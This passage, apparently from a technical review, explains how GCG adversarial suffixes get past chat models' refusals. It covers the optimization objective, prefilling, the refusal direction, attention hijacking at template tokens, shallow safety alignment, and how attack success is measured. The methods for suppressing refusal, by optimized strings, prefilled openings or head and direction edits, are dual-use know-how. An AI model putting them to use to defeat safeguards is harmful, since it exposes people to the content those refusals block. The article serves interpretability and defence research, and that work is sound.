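# How adversarial suffixes and optimized jailbreak strings act inside a language model

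## Optimized attack strings and the parts of a model they act on

An adversarial suffix is a short sequence of tokens, found by automated search and usually gibberish to a human reader, that makes a chat model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The user writes the request in plain words and appends the suffix. Security researchers call any input that gets past a model's refusals a jailbreak. Early jailbreaks were mostly readable, such as a role-play or a bedtime story written to include dangerous instructions. An adversarial suffix has no such storyline, and reading it seldom explains why it works, so researchers have looked for the explanation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into a reply.

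Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sorted chat models' refusals into four groups: harmful or disallowed content, abilities the model lacks, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that the model turns down by mistake. Adversarial suffixes target refusals of harmful content. Researchers usually take the harmful requests they test from public benchmarks, most often AdvBench, whose 500 instructions cover topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and discrimination.

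### The search behind the strings

Most of the strings in this literature come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The search aims at an opening sentence in which the model agrees and repeats the request, along the lines of "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. Its loss is the negative log probability of that opening:

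$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(y_{1:H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, string included, and $y_{1:H}$ is the target opening. If the model gives the opening a probability of 1 in 100, the loss is about 4.6; at 1 in 2 it is about 0.7. The rest of the answer does not affect the loss. Zou and colleagues relied on the tendency of a model that starts by agreeing to continue that way. Attackers were already exploiting this tendency through prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply themselves. The target repeats the request because, with "Sure" alone, the search could settle on a string that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", which produces an agreeable opening and nothing harmful.

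GCG optimizes a string to raise the probability of a few words. The loss has no term for refusal, harm or attention, so any effect the string has on them inside the model is a by-product.

Because tokens are discrete, the search has to swap whole tokens. Trying every token at every position would take too much computation, so GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each position. This gives a rough linear estimate of how much each possible swap would lower the loss. GCG then runs the model on a random sample of the promising swaps, keeps the one with the lowest measured loss, and repeats the process for another round. In the original experiments, the strings were 20 tokens long and the search ran for 500 rounds.

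The search can fit a string to one request or to many. To fit many, it minimizes the sum of their losses, adding a new request only once the string works on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues tried both methods on 2023 models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, separate searches found a working string for 56% of requests, whereas a single string fitted to 25 requests worked on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 requests outside the search. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate was at least 98% in each setting. One possible reason for the shared string's surprising advantage on Llama-2 is that fitting to many requests steers the search away from strings that make the model produce the agreeing sentence and then refuse. A string fitted to one request often works on others too. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, fitted 1,200 strings to one request each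 on Gemma-2-2B, and most of them worked on more than 2% of 741 requests.

The 2023 success rates are a poor guide to newer models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. A judge model classified the answers to only 4.0% of AdvBench requests as harmful. They used a fairly small search budget, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

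### Tokens, layers and the order of reading

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer then adds to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

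$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention heads and $m$ is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network. The MLP works on each position by itself. Only attention moves information from one position to another.

An attention head at a given position assigns a weight to each position it can read, and the weights sum to one. It multiplies a transformed copy of the vector at each of those positions by its weight, then adds the total to the residual stream at its own position. If the tokens of an adversarial suffix receive 0.7 of a head's weight, only 0.3 remains for the request and everything else in the prompt. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally describes the residual stream as a running sum to which each component adds its output, so an analyst can calculate how much of the sum came from a particular head or stretch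 of the input.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a chat model the request comes before the string, so the activations at the request's tokens are the same in every layer with or without the string. The string can affect only the activations at its own tokens and at the template tokens and reply that follow.

Template tokens are the fixed markers that a chat format puts around each message. After the user's text, they close the user's turn and open the assistant's, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains is the model's cue to begin a reply. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) documents the different markers used by Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. The markers after the user's text carry no content and are identical for every request, but because they come last, attention at their positions can draw on the whole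 request. The model computes the first token of its reply from the residual stream at the last marker, so any difference between a prompt that leads to "I can't help" and one that leads to "Sure" has to be present there before the reply starts.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for that difference at the template tokens. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream, and subtracted one average from the other:

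$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This is the difference in means at layer $l$ and template position $i$. As a made-up example with two coordinates, suppose two harmful requests give the activations (4, 4) and (6, 6), with mean (5, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference is $r$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation onto this direction is its dot product with $\hat{r}$, which is 7 for the harmful mean and 2 for the harmless mean.

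A new harmful request with activation (4, 7) has a projection of 2.4 + 5.6 = 8. Subtracting 8$\hat{r}$ removes the direction and gives (−0.8, 0.6), which reduces the projection to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation (3, 0) gives (6, 4) and raises the projection from 1.8 to 6.8, close to the harmful average.

Each layer and template position yields its own candidate vector. Using separate validation prompts, Arditi and colleagues chose the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, with little other effect on the model. They then ran two tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In the first, they removed the vector's direction at every layer and position while the model answered 100 harmful instructions, which reduced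 refusals and increased unsafe answers. In the second, they added the vector at a single layer while the model answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The two tests make a strong case that the direction controls refusal in these models, though not completely. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, a permanent weight edit equivalent to removing the direction gave Llama-2 7B an attack success rate of 79.9% without its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), but only 22.6% with it. Qwen 7B showed no such gap. It is also unclear what the direction represents. It is computed by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so, as Arditi and colleagues point out, it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than the decision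 to refuse. Some later work uses a different comparison. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which studies Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not.

The claim that a single direction controls refusal has also needed qualifying. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals, and in Gemma-2-9B the typical cosine similarity between two of them was only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Adding any of the 11 still made the models they tested refuse more, with a similar increase in wrongly refused harmless requests. Removing the safety direction was more selective, ending most refusals of harmful content but leaving refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The safety direction is the relevant one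 for adversarial suffixes, and the 2024 result holds up reasonably well for it.

### Projection, knockout and patching

Projection is the easiest way to track refusal through a run, and Arditi and colleagues used a version of it to trace one adversarial suffix through Qwen 1.8B. But it discards most of the activation. In the two-coordinate example, a string that moved the harmful request from (4, 7) to (7, −2) would lower its projection to 2.6, near the harmless average, although (7, −2) resembles none of the harmless activations. Many studies instead report cosine similarity, which divides out the activation's length. If an activation doubles in length without changing direction, its projection doubles but its cosine similarity stays the same. A low value on either measure shows that the refusal signal is weak where it was measured, but not that the weak signal lets the request through.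 Testing that requires restoring the signal and checking whether the model refuses again.

Geva and colleagues devised an intervention called attention knockout to study how models recall facts. It sets a head's attention score for a chosen pair of positions to minus infinity before the head computes its weights, so the corresponding weight is exactly zero. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, this can stop the last position from attending to "Beats Music". Blocking attention to the subject across a band of middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60% in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

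A large drop under knockout is good evidence that the behaviour depends on that route, but a small drop is weaker evidence that it does not, since the same information may have arrived through a third token. Blocking attention to an adversarial suffix also shifts attention to the remaining tokens, including the request, because a head's attention weights must still sum to one. If the model then refuses, knockout alone cannot show whether the cause is the loss of what the suffix contributed or the increased attention to the request.

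Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter stores the activations from the Paris run, then repeats the Rome run, replacing one activation with its stored counterpart. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. For jailbreaks, the natural pair is the same request with a string that works and with one that fails.

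Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the copied part is sufficient to restore it, while copying the other way tests whether that part is necessary. The two tests can give different results. In the paper's toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which responds to the combination. Breaking either one spoils the answer, so both are necessary. Restoring the neuron's output alone is sufficient, because that output already reflects what the head did. Similarly, a successful patch at the template tokens would show that the information is present there by that point, but not which earlier step produced it.

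In models with backup heads that take over when a main head fails, however, a test that breaks one head at a time will understate how much the main head normally does. Results also hold only for the kind of prompts in the test, and they depend on technical choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covers models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretation. Some ways of corrupting the prompt also seemed to push the model into states it would not normally enter.

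### Deciding whether an attack has worked

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without complying with it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, choosing weights that supported harmful answers. When they also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Sorting replies into only refusals and harmful answers would misclassify this text.

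The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as harmful compliance. Zou and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the model made a reasonable effort to do what the user asked, which they noted might take human judgment. Much of the work since has instead used a program that searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and records a success if it finds none. This method takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still used a list of 30 such phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 replies, alongside a judge model.

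Phrase matching misleads in both directions. A reply that apologises and then complies counts as a failure, while nonsense, evasion and refusals in unusual words all count as successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an extreme case. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching and 2.7% by a judge model. Of 50 replies from Vicuna-7B that they inspected, 31 merely translated the request back into English. GCG's figures shrink less, but they shrink on every model for which both measures exist:

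| Model under GCG | Success by refusal phrases | Success by judge model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 34% | 18% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 34% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 28% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | Tan and colleagues |

Vicuna's row needs a further correction. The judge marked 24% of Vicuna's replies as successes even without an attack, so the string added only ten percentage points.

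The judge in the first three rows was Qwen3-30B working from the written criteria of StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme that gives a refusal zero and grades any other reply on how specific and how convincing it is. With both grades on a scale from 1 to 5, the score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague reply with $s$ = 2 and $c$ = 3 scores 0.375 and falls short of the threshold of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues set. Phrase matching would have counted it in full.

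Judges make mistakes as well, though fewer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 replies, some from GCG attacks. A StrongREJECT judge agreed with the humans 89.5% of the time, the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark 88.3%, and the best of the six, JADES, 92.3%. An error rate of around 10% matters little when a string works on most requests, but when it works on only a few per cent, the errors can outnumber the real successes. Errors can also distort comparisons between models if the judge makes more of them on one model's style of reply than on another's, a problem that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines.

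The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each try has a 1% chance of success and tries are independent, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B plain harmful requests, without an attack string, 100 times each, and the judge found at least one success for half of the requests. A success rate that counts the best of many samples therefore doesn't measure the string's effect on a typical run, which is what researchers need to study the mechanism.

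Ben-Tov and colleagues measured attention across nearly 900,000 combinations of request and string. They used StrongREJECT's trained classifier, counting grades of 0.65 and above as successes, 0.35 and below as failures, and anything in between as borderline.

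## The path from the string to the first words of the reply

An adversarial suffix can influence the reply by two routes. The template tokens that follow the suffix can attend to it and carry its influence forward, or the reply tokens can attend to it directly. Only the first route can affect the first word of the reply, because the model computes that word at the last template token.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the routes in Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model from Google. They took 1,000 successful attacks from their nearly 900,000 combinations of request and string and reran them with attention knockout. When they blocked attention from the string to the template tokens, nearly all the attacks failed, although the reply tokens could still attend to the string. Blocking other paths stopped only some of the attacks.

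### Controls and the reverse test

A refusal after knockout has two possible explanations. The information that the string adds at the template tokens might shape the whole reply, or it might determine only the first word or two. In the second case, the model continues as it began, so a reply that starts with "I cannot" remains a refusal whatever the later tokens attend to.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used two controls to separate these. In one, they forced the reply to begin with dummy tokens, so that the model chose its first real word at a position with direct access to the string. In the other, they prefilled an agreement of the kind GCG searches for. The template tokens still mattered. Even with the agreement in place, most strings lost over 60% of their successes when knockout cut them off from the template tokens.

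Later reply tokens can attend to the template tokens, which is probably how the string's effect on them lasts beyond the opening of the reply. The attacks that survived must have relied on the agreement itself, the direct route, or both.

To test whether the route is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues built 300 matched pairs, each with one failed and one successful attack. They used activation patching to copy the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, changing nothing else. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

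Patching doesn't block attention, so it avoids knockout's side effect of shifting attention onto the request. But each copied output combines contributions from all the tokens that the template tokens attend to, including the request. Patching shows that the difference between success and failure has reached the template tokens through attention. It can't show how much of that difference comes from what the string adds and how much comes from a weaker contribution by the request. The dominance score measures this split.

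### Safety training that reaches only the first few words

A handful of template tokens can decide a harmful reply that runs to hundreds of tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) suggest why in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its reply, and call this shallow safety alignment.

The argument rests on how a model assigns probability to a text. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

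$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that before safety training a model gives the first token of a harmful reply a probability of 0.5 and the rest, given that token, a probability of 0.8. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.4. Training that cuts only the first factor to 0.001 lowers the total to 0.0008, and the model looks safe. But if anything supplies the first token, the rest still has a probability of 0.8.

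Refusals start in very few ways. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then started the replies of the base models, which had pre-training but no safety training, with such openings. The Llama-2-7B base model answered harfully in 68.6% of cases without a forced opening and in 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma-7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text seldom grants a request after apologising for refusing it, so a model can learn this pattern in pre-training, and safety training needs to add little beyond the opening.

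To see whether training had in fact stopped there, they compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, along harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next, and it is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the base model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

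Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by complying. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on rewards for its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings for the reward to penalise.

They supported the account by changing the depth of the training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and in half of the cases the refusal came after between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The result was text that breaks off mid-instruction and declines. The retrained model diverged from the base model much further into a harmful answer, and its quality on ordinary instructions barely fell, with a win rate of 49.5% against a reference model, compared with 51.8% before. Attack success changed as follows:

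| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens prefilled | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens prefilled | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

A second experiment protected the first words of the reply without changing the refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones, and only loosely constrained the rest, the rate rose only to 4.6%. Most of the model's safety therefore seemed to depend on those few predictions.

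How far safety training reaches into a reply varies, and newer methods can extend it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged preference training with the standard form on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, staged training suppressed the tokens 2.7 times as strongly on average, and it made the models more resistant to prefilling. The models in most jailbreak studies are well described as shallowly trained, but a model trained in stages might respond differently to the same string.

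A shallowly trained model still carries safety information after the opening of its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. The activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless text far more clearly than those at the reply's own tokens. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' result, since a string that controls the template tokens controls the positions where a safety signal is easiest to find.

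### More than a forced "Sure"

GCG's objective and shallow training together suggest that the string makes "Sure, here is" the most likely opening, and the model then completes the reply because it tends to continue what it has begun. Qi and colleagues explain adversarial suffixes this way.

For some models, making the reply open with an agreement is enough to get most requests answered. *Sockpuppetting* tried three prefilled agreements and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. The combined success rate was 99% on Qwen3-8B and 90% on Llama-3.1-8B, in some cases far above the paper's own results with GCG. On Gemma-7B it was 22%. That model refused most requests, or at least gave no harmful answer, even after the forced agreement, so a string that only forced the agreement would fail on those requests too.

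*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) looked for the parts of the model that drive continuation and refusal, using a jailbreak that exploits the tendency to continue a text. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack worked on 16.0% of AdvBench requests. Zeroing three attention heads that favour continuation lowered the success rate to 11.2%, and zeroing three that favour refusal raised it to 34.0%, while zeroing random heads left it at 15.6%. The changes went in the same directions on two other benchmarks. Continuation and refusal thus seem to depend on partly separate heads, and an agreeing opening strengthens the tendency to continue without necessarily weakening the tendency to refuse.

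With some strings, the same split appears when the model writes the agreeing sentence and then refuses. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) found that the standard target often leads to incomplete or unrealistic answers. Replacing it with openings suited to each model raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80% under a stricter standard of success. Part of that gain may come from an easier search, because the new openings were also chosen for being fairly likely under the model already. Even so, the gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that any agreeing opening is enough.

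Ben-Tov and colleagues found that adversarial strings make prefilled attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, more successful. This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that a string works only by producing the opening, because such a string would add nothing once the opening was already written. Their knockout control supports the same conclusion, since the string's route to the template tokens still mattered after the model's agreement was in place.

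Results from Qi and colleagues' retrained Llama-2 also suggest that a GCG string, which stays in the prompt for the whole reply, weakens refusal beyond the opening. After deeper training, prefilling even 40 tokens of a harmful answer led to a harmful continuation only 4.5% of the time, but GCG still succeeded on 18.4% of the same benchmark's instructions. The comparison is rough because a prefilled answer and a GCG string differ in several ways, and Qi and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this effect.

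Some strings also work on requests they weren't optimized for, which is hard to explain if a string only forces a particular opening phrase. The target sentence repeats one particular request, so a string that merely made that sentence likely should be of little use for another. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* optimized strings for single requests on Llama-2, and the best of 50 worked on 92% of all the harmful requests. The paper's title reflects a different explanation, that such strings suppress refusal itself. The agreeing opening would then be one effect of weaker refusal. Forced agreement is still a fair description of what GCG searches for, and probably of how its weaker strings work.

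### Tests of the route in 2026

Researchers have since intervened on the same route in other models, usually with different methods. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) imitated an attack without using a string. At a position at the end of the instruction, the experimenters shifted the output of selected attention heads:

$$o^{(l,h)} \leftarrow o^{(l,h)} - 0.8\, r^{(l,h)}$$

Here $o$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $r$ is a vector specific to that head. Changing only eight heads raised the success rate of harmful requests from almost zero to 95.0% on Llama-3 and 81.6% on Llama-2. The replies stayed coherent, and changing random heads had no such effect. Like the patching result on Gemma-2-2B, this shows that a change in attention's output near the end of the prompt can be enough to produce compliance. But the experimenters supplied the vectors, so the result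 doesn't show whether a GCG string changes the same eight heads.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* kept the strings unchanged and varied how strongly they influenced the model. An attention sink is a token that draws far more attention than its content seems to warrant, and tokens in adversarial suffixes often become sinks. The paper reports that weakening the influence of these tokens cut attack success by up to 84%, while amplifying it raised success by up to 276%. The pattern held across several models and several methods of finding strings, though these figures are the largest changes, not typical ones. An effect in both directions is better evidence that the sinks contribute to the attack than a drop alone, which could come from general damage to the model.

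Researchers have begun to study what information passes along this path. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) identified the heads in Mistral, Llama-3 and Gemma that attend most to the safety instructions in the prompt. Zeroing up to 20 of these heads reversed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each model. But placing five adversarial tokens before the prompt drew attention away from the safety instructions in the layers containing those heads. With these tokens, Mistral complied with 36% of requests and Llama-3 with 30%. In one Mistral example, a head went from giving 76% of its attention to the safety instructions to giving 74% to the adversarial tokens.

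If losing the safety instructions were enough, silencing the heads should have worked too. More likely, the heads bring in something that weakens refusal from the tokens they now attend to. The comparison is inexact because the attack acted on whole layers, including many heads that the zeroing test left unchanged. Zeroing the heads had almost no effect, which also seems to conflict with the Llama-2 result above, where zeroing three refusal heads doubled the success rate. The Llama-2 prompts already contained a jailbreak, which may have weakened refusal enough for the loss of a few heads to matter.

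*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports a contrary result for readable jailbreaks. It examined wrappers, meaning text that an attacker puts around a request. Harmful wrappers drew attention towards themselves, but by nearly the same amount whether the model complied or refused, so the amount of attention does not predict whether a wrapper succeeds. Partly scaling down the important attention heads had weak and inconsistent effects, although removing carefully chosen heads did reduce compliance and mostly spared harmless requests. GCG strings may differ, but the finding is a good reason to distinguish the path through which a string affects the reply from the amount of attention along that path.

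*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* applied patching to four safety classifiers from the BERT family, which label a text as safe or unsafe and write no reply. It found that the adversarial signal first forms in early MLP layers at the string's own tokens, before attention carries it to other positions. A chat model could well follow the same order, since its template tokens can only pick up what earlier layers have computed at the string. But the match is only partial, because these classifiers have no template tokens before a reply and their tokens can attend in both directions.

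The route through the template tokens also depends on where the string stands. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on five chat models of about 7 billion parameters, once with the string after the request and once with it before. They used 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | String before the request | String after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 10% | 11% |
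| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither putting the string before the request nor putting it after was consistently better. When the string came after the request, it received more attention than the request in later layers, in line with Ben-Tov and colleagues. When the string came first, the request received most of the attention in most layers, even when the attack worked, and the string received more only in earlier layers.

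The request's tokens can attend to a string placed before them, so the string can change the activations at the request before the template tokens attend to them. An adversarial suffix lacks this route because it comes after the request. Attention knockout between the string and the template tokens would leave the route open. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the target opening, which come after the template tokens, so a string before the request may still have a strong effect at the template tokens. The knockout result on Gemma-2-2B therefore may not extend beyond strings in the usual position after the request.

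## How the string draws attention away from the request

Arditi and colleagues first observed this shift in Qwen 1.8B, using one adversarial suffix that worked on many requests. They collected 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a new random string of the same length. In each run they recorded what the attention heads added to the residual stream at the last template token.

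Arditi and colleagues projected each head's output onto the refusal direction to find the heads that matter most for refusal. With the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, a head that adds (2, 1) to the residual stream contributes 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 along that direction. If a string changes the head's output to (1, −0.5), the contribution drops to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. They picked the eight heads with the largest contributions on plain harmful requests and compared how those heads behaved across the three runs.

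With the adversarial suffix, these eight heads contributed far less to the refusal direction. On a plain harmful request they attended mostly to the request, but when the suffix was added they attended to the suffix instead. Random strings of the same length did not have this effect. Arditi and colleagues described the suffix as "hijacking" the heads' attention, and later papers kept the term.

The comparison with random strings rules out two other explanations for the shift in attention. Any added text takes some attention from the request, because a head's attention weights must sum to one. And heads chosen for their unusually high values in one set of runs will tend to look less extreme in another. Both effects would also appear with random strings. The comparison can't establish that the shift in attention causes the model to comply, since nobody moved the attention back to see whether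 the model refused again. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one string in one model.

### The same shift in larger models

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, tracked attention during the GCG search in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each head, they summed the attention from the prompt's last token to the request, then divided that sum by its value when the request appears alone. This ratio is the attention rate, so a head whose attention to the request falls from 0.50 to 0.15 has a rate of 0.3.

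The search covered 100 AdvBench requests, with strings of 60 tokens and 2,000 rounds. In Gemma-2-9B, the median attention rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during the search. The other three models showed the same pattern. The rate started below 1 because the 60 extra tokens took roughly a fifth of the attention even before the search had improved the string.

The median over all heads includes heads that have nothing to do with refusal, and a drop from 0.010 to 0.003 gives the same ratio as a drop from 0.50 to 0.15. Hu and colleagues' result therefore shows how widespread the shift is, and Arditi and colleagues found it in the heads most likely to matter.

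*AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar trend in Llama-2-7B-Chat. As the search went on, attention to the string rose along with the attack success rate. Attention to the request and the system prompt mostly fell, especially in the first 50 rounds. Wang and colleagues measured attention only in the last layer, and from the tokens of the target opening rather than the template tokens. Their figures therefore describe a later stage of processing than the one where Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout had its effect.

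They also measured attention to the request under other attacks. In-context attacks put an example of a harmful question and its answer before the request, and AutoDAN evolves a readable prompt around it. Attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not follow attention in any simple way:

| Prompt | Average attention to a request token | Success by refusal phrases | Success by GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
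| Request alone | 0.077 | 0% | 0% |
| In-context example | 0.054 | 0% | 0% |
| GCG string | 0.046 | 51% | 48% |
| AutoDAN | 0.012 | 56% | 35% |

The in-context example reduced attention to the request by about 30% but had no success, while GCG reduced it by about 40% and succeeded on roughly half of the requests. With GCG's starting string, before optimization, attention to the request was 0.058, so if the measurements are comparable, more than half of GCG's reduction in the last layer came from adding text of any kind. This share is larger than in Hu and colleagues' data, and it is a good reason to control for length before interpreting a drop in attention as a hijack.

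AutoDAN reduced attention to the request by far the most and avoided the stock refusal phrases most often, yet the judge counted fewer of its replies as harmful than GCG's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to replies drifting off topic when the request receives too little attention. The success rates measured by refusal phrases and by the judge differ by 21 percentage points for AutoDAN and 3 for GCG, which fits this explanation.

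An effective string has to reduce the request's influence on whether the model refuses, while preserving enough of its influence for the model to answer it. The reply opening that GCG optimizes for repeats the request, so a string that removed the request's influence entirely would make that opening less likely and raise the loss. A string can meet both requirements because refusal and topic can depend on different attention heads and positions. Once the answer has begun, its tokens can also attend to the unaltered request.

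### From attention weights to contributions

All of these figures are attention weights, and a weight measures how much of a token's vector a head copies, not how large that vector is. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a token whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a token whose transformed vector has length 2. The first token adds a vector of length 0.08, and the second adds one of length 0.4, which is five times as long even though the second token has a quarter of the weight.

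Attention sinks are tokens that can absorb attention while contributing almost nothing. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* gives the marker at the start of a prompt, punctuation and template tokens as examples. A string could in principle act purely as a sink, in which case it would do damage only by drawing attention away from the request.

Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured what the tokens contribute to the output of attention. That output is a sum over source tokens, so it splits exactly. At position $i$ in a given layer, the output is

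$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} c_{j \to i}, \qquad c_{j \to i} = \sum_h A^{h}_{i,j}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, x_j$$

where $A^{h}_{i,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, $x_j$ is the vector the layer reads there, and the matrices $W_V^{h}$ and $W_O^{h}$ transform that vector before the head adds it to the residual stream. Adding up the terms for all the tokens of the string gives the string's contribution, and doing the same for the request gives the request's.

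The contributions are vectors that may point in different directions, so turning them into shares takes one more step. The dominance score of a group of tokens $G$ is the part of its contribution that lies along the total output, divided by the length of that output:

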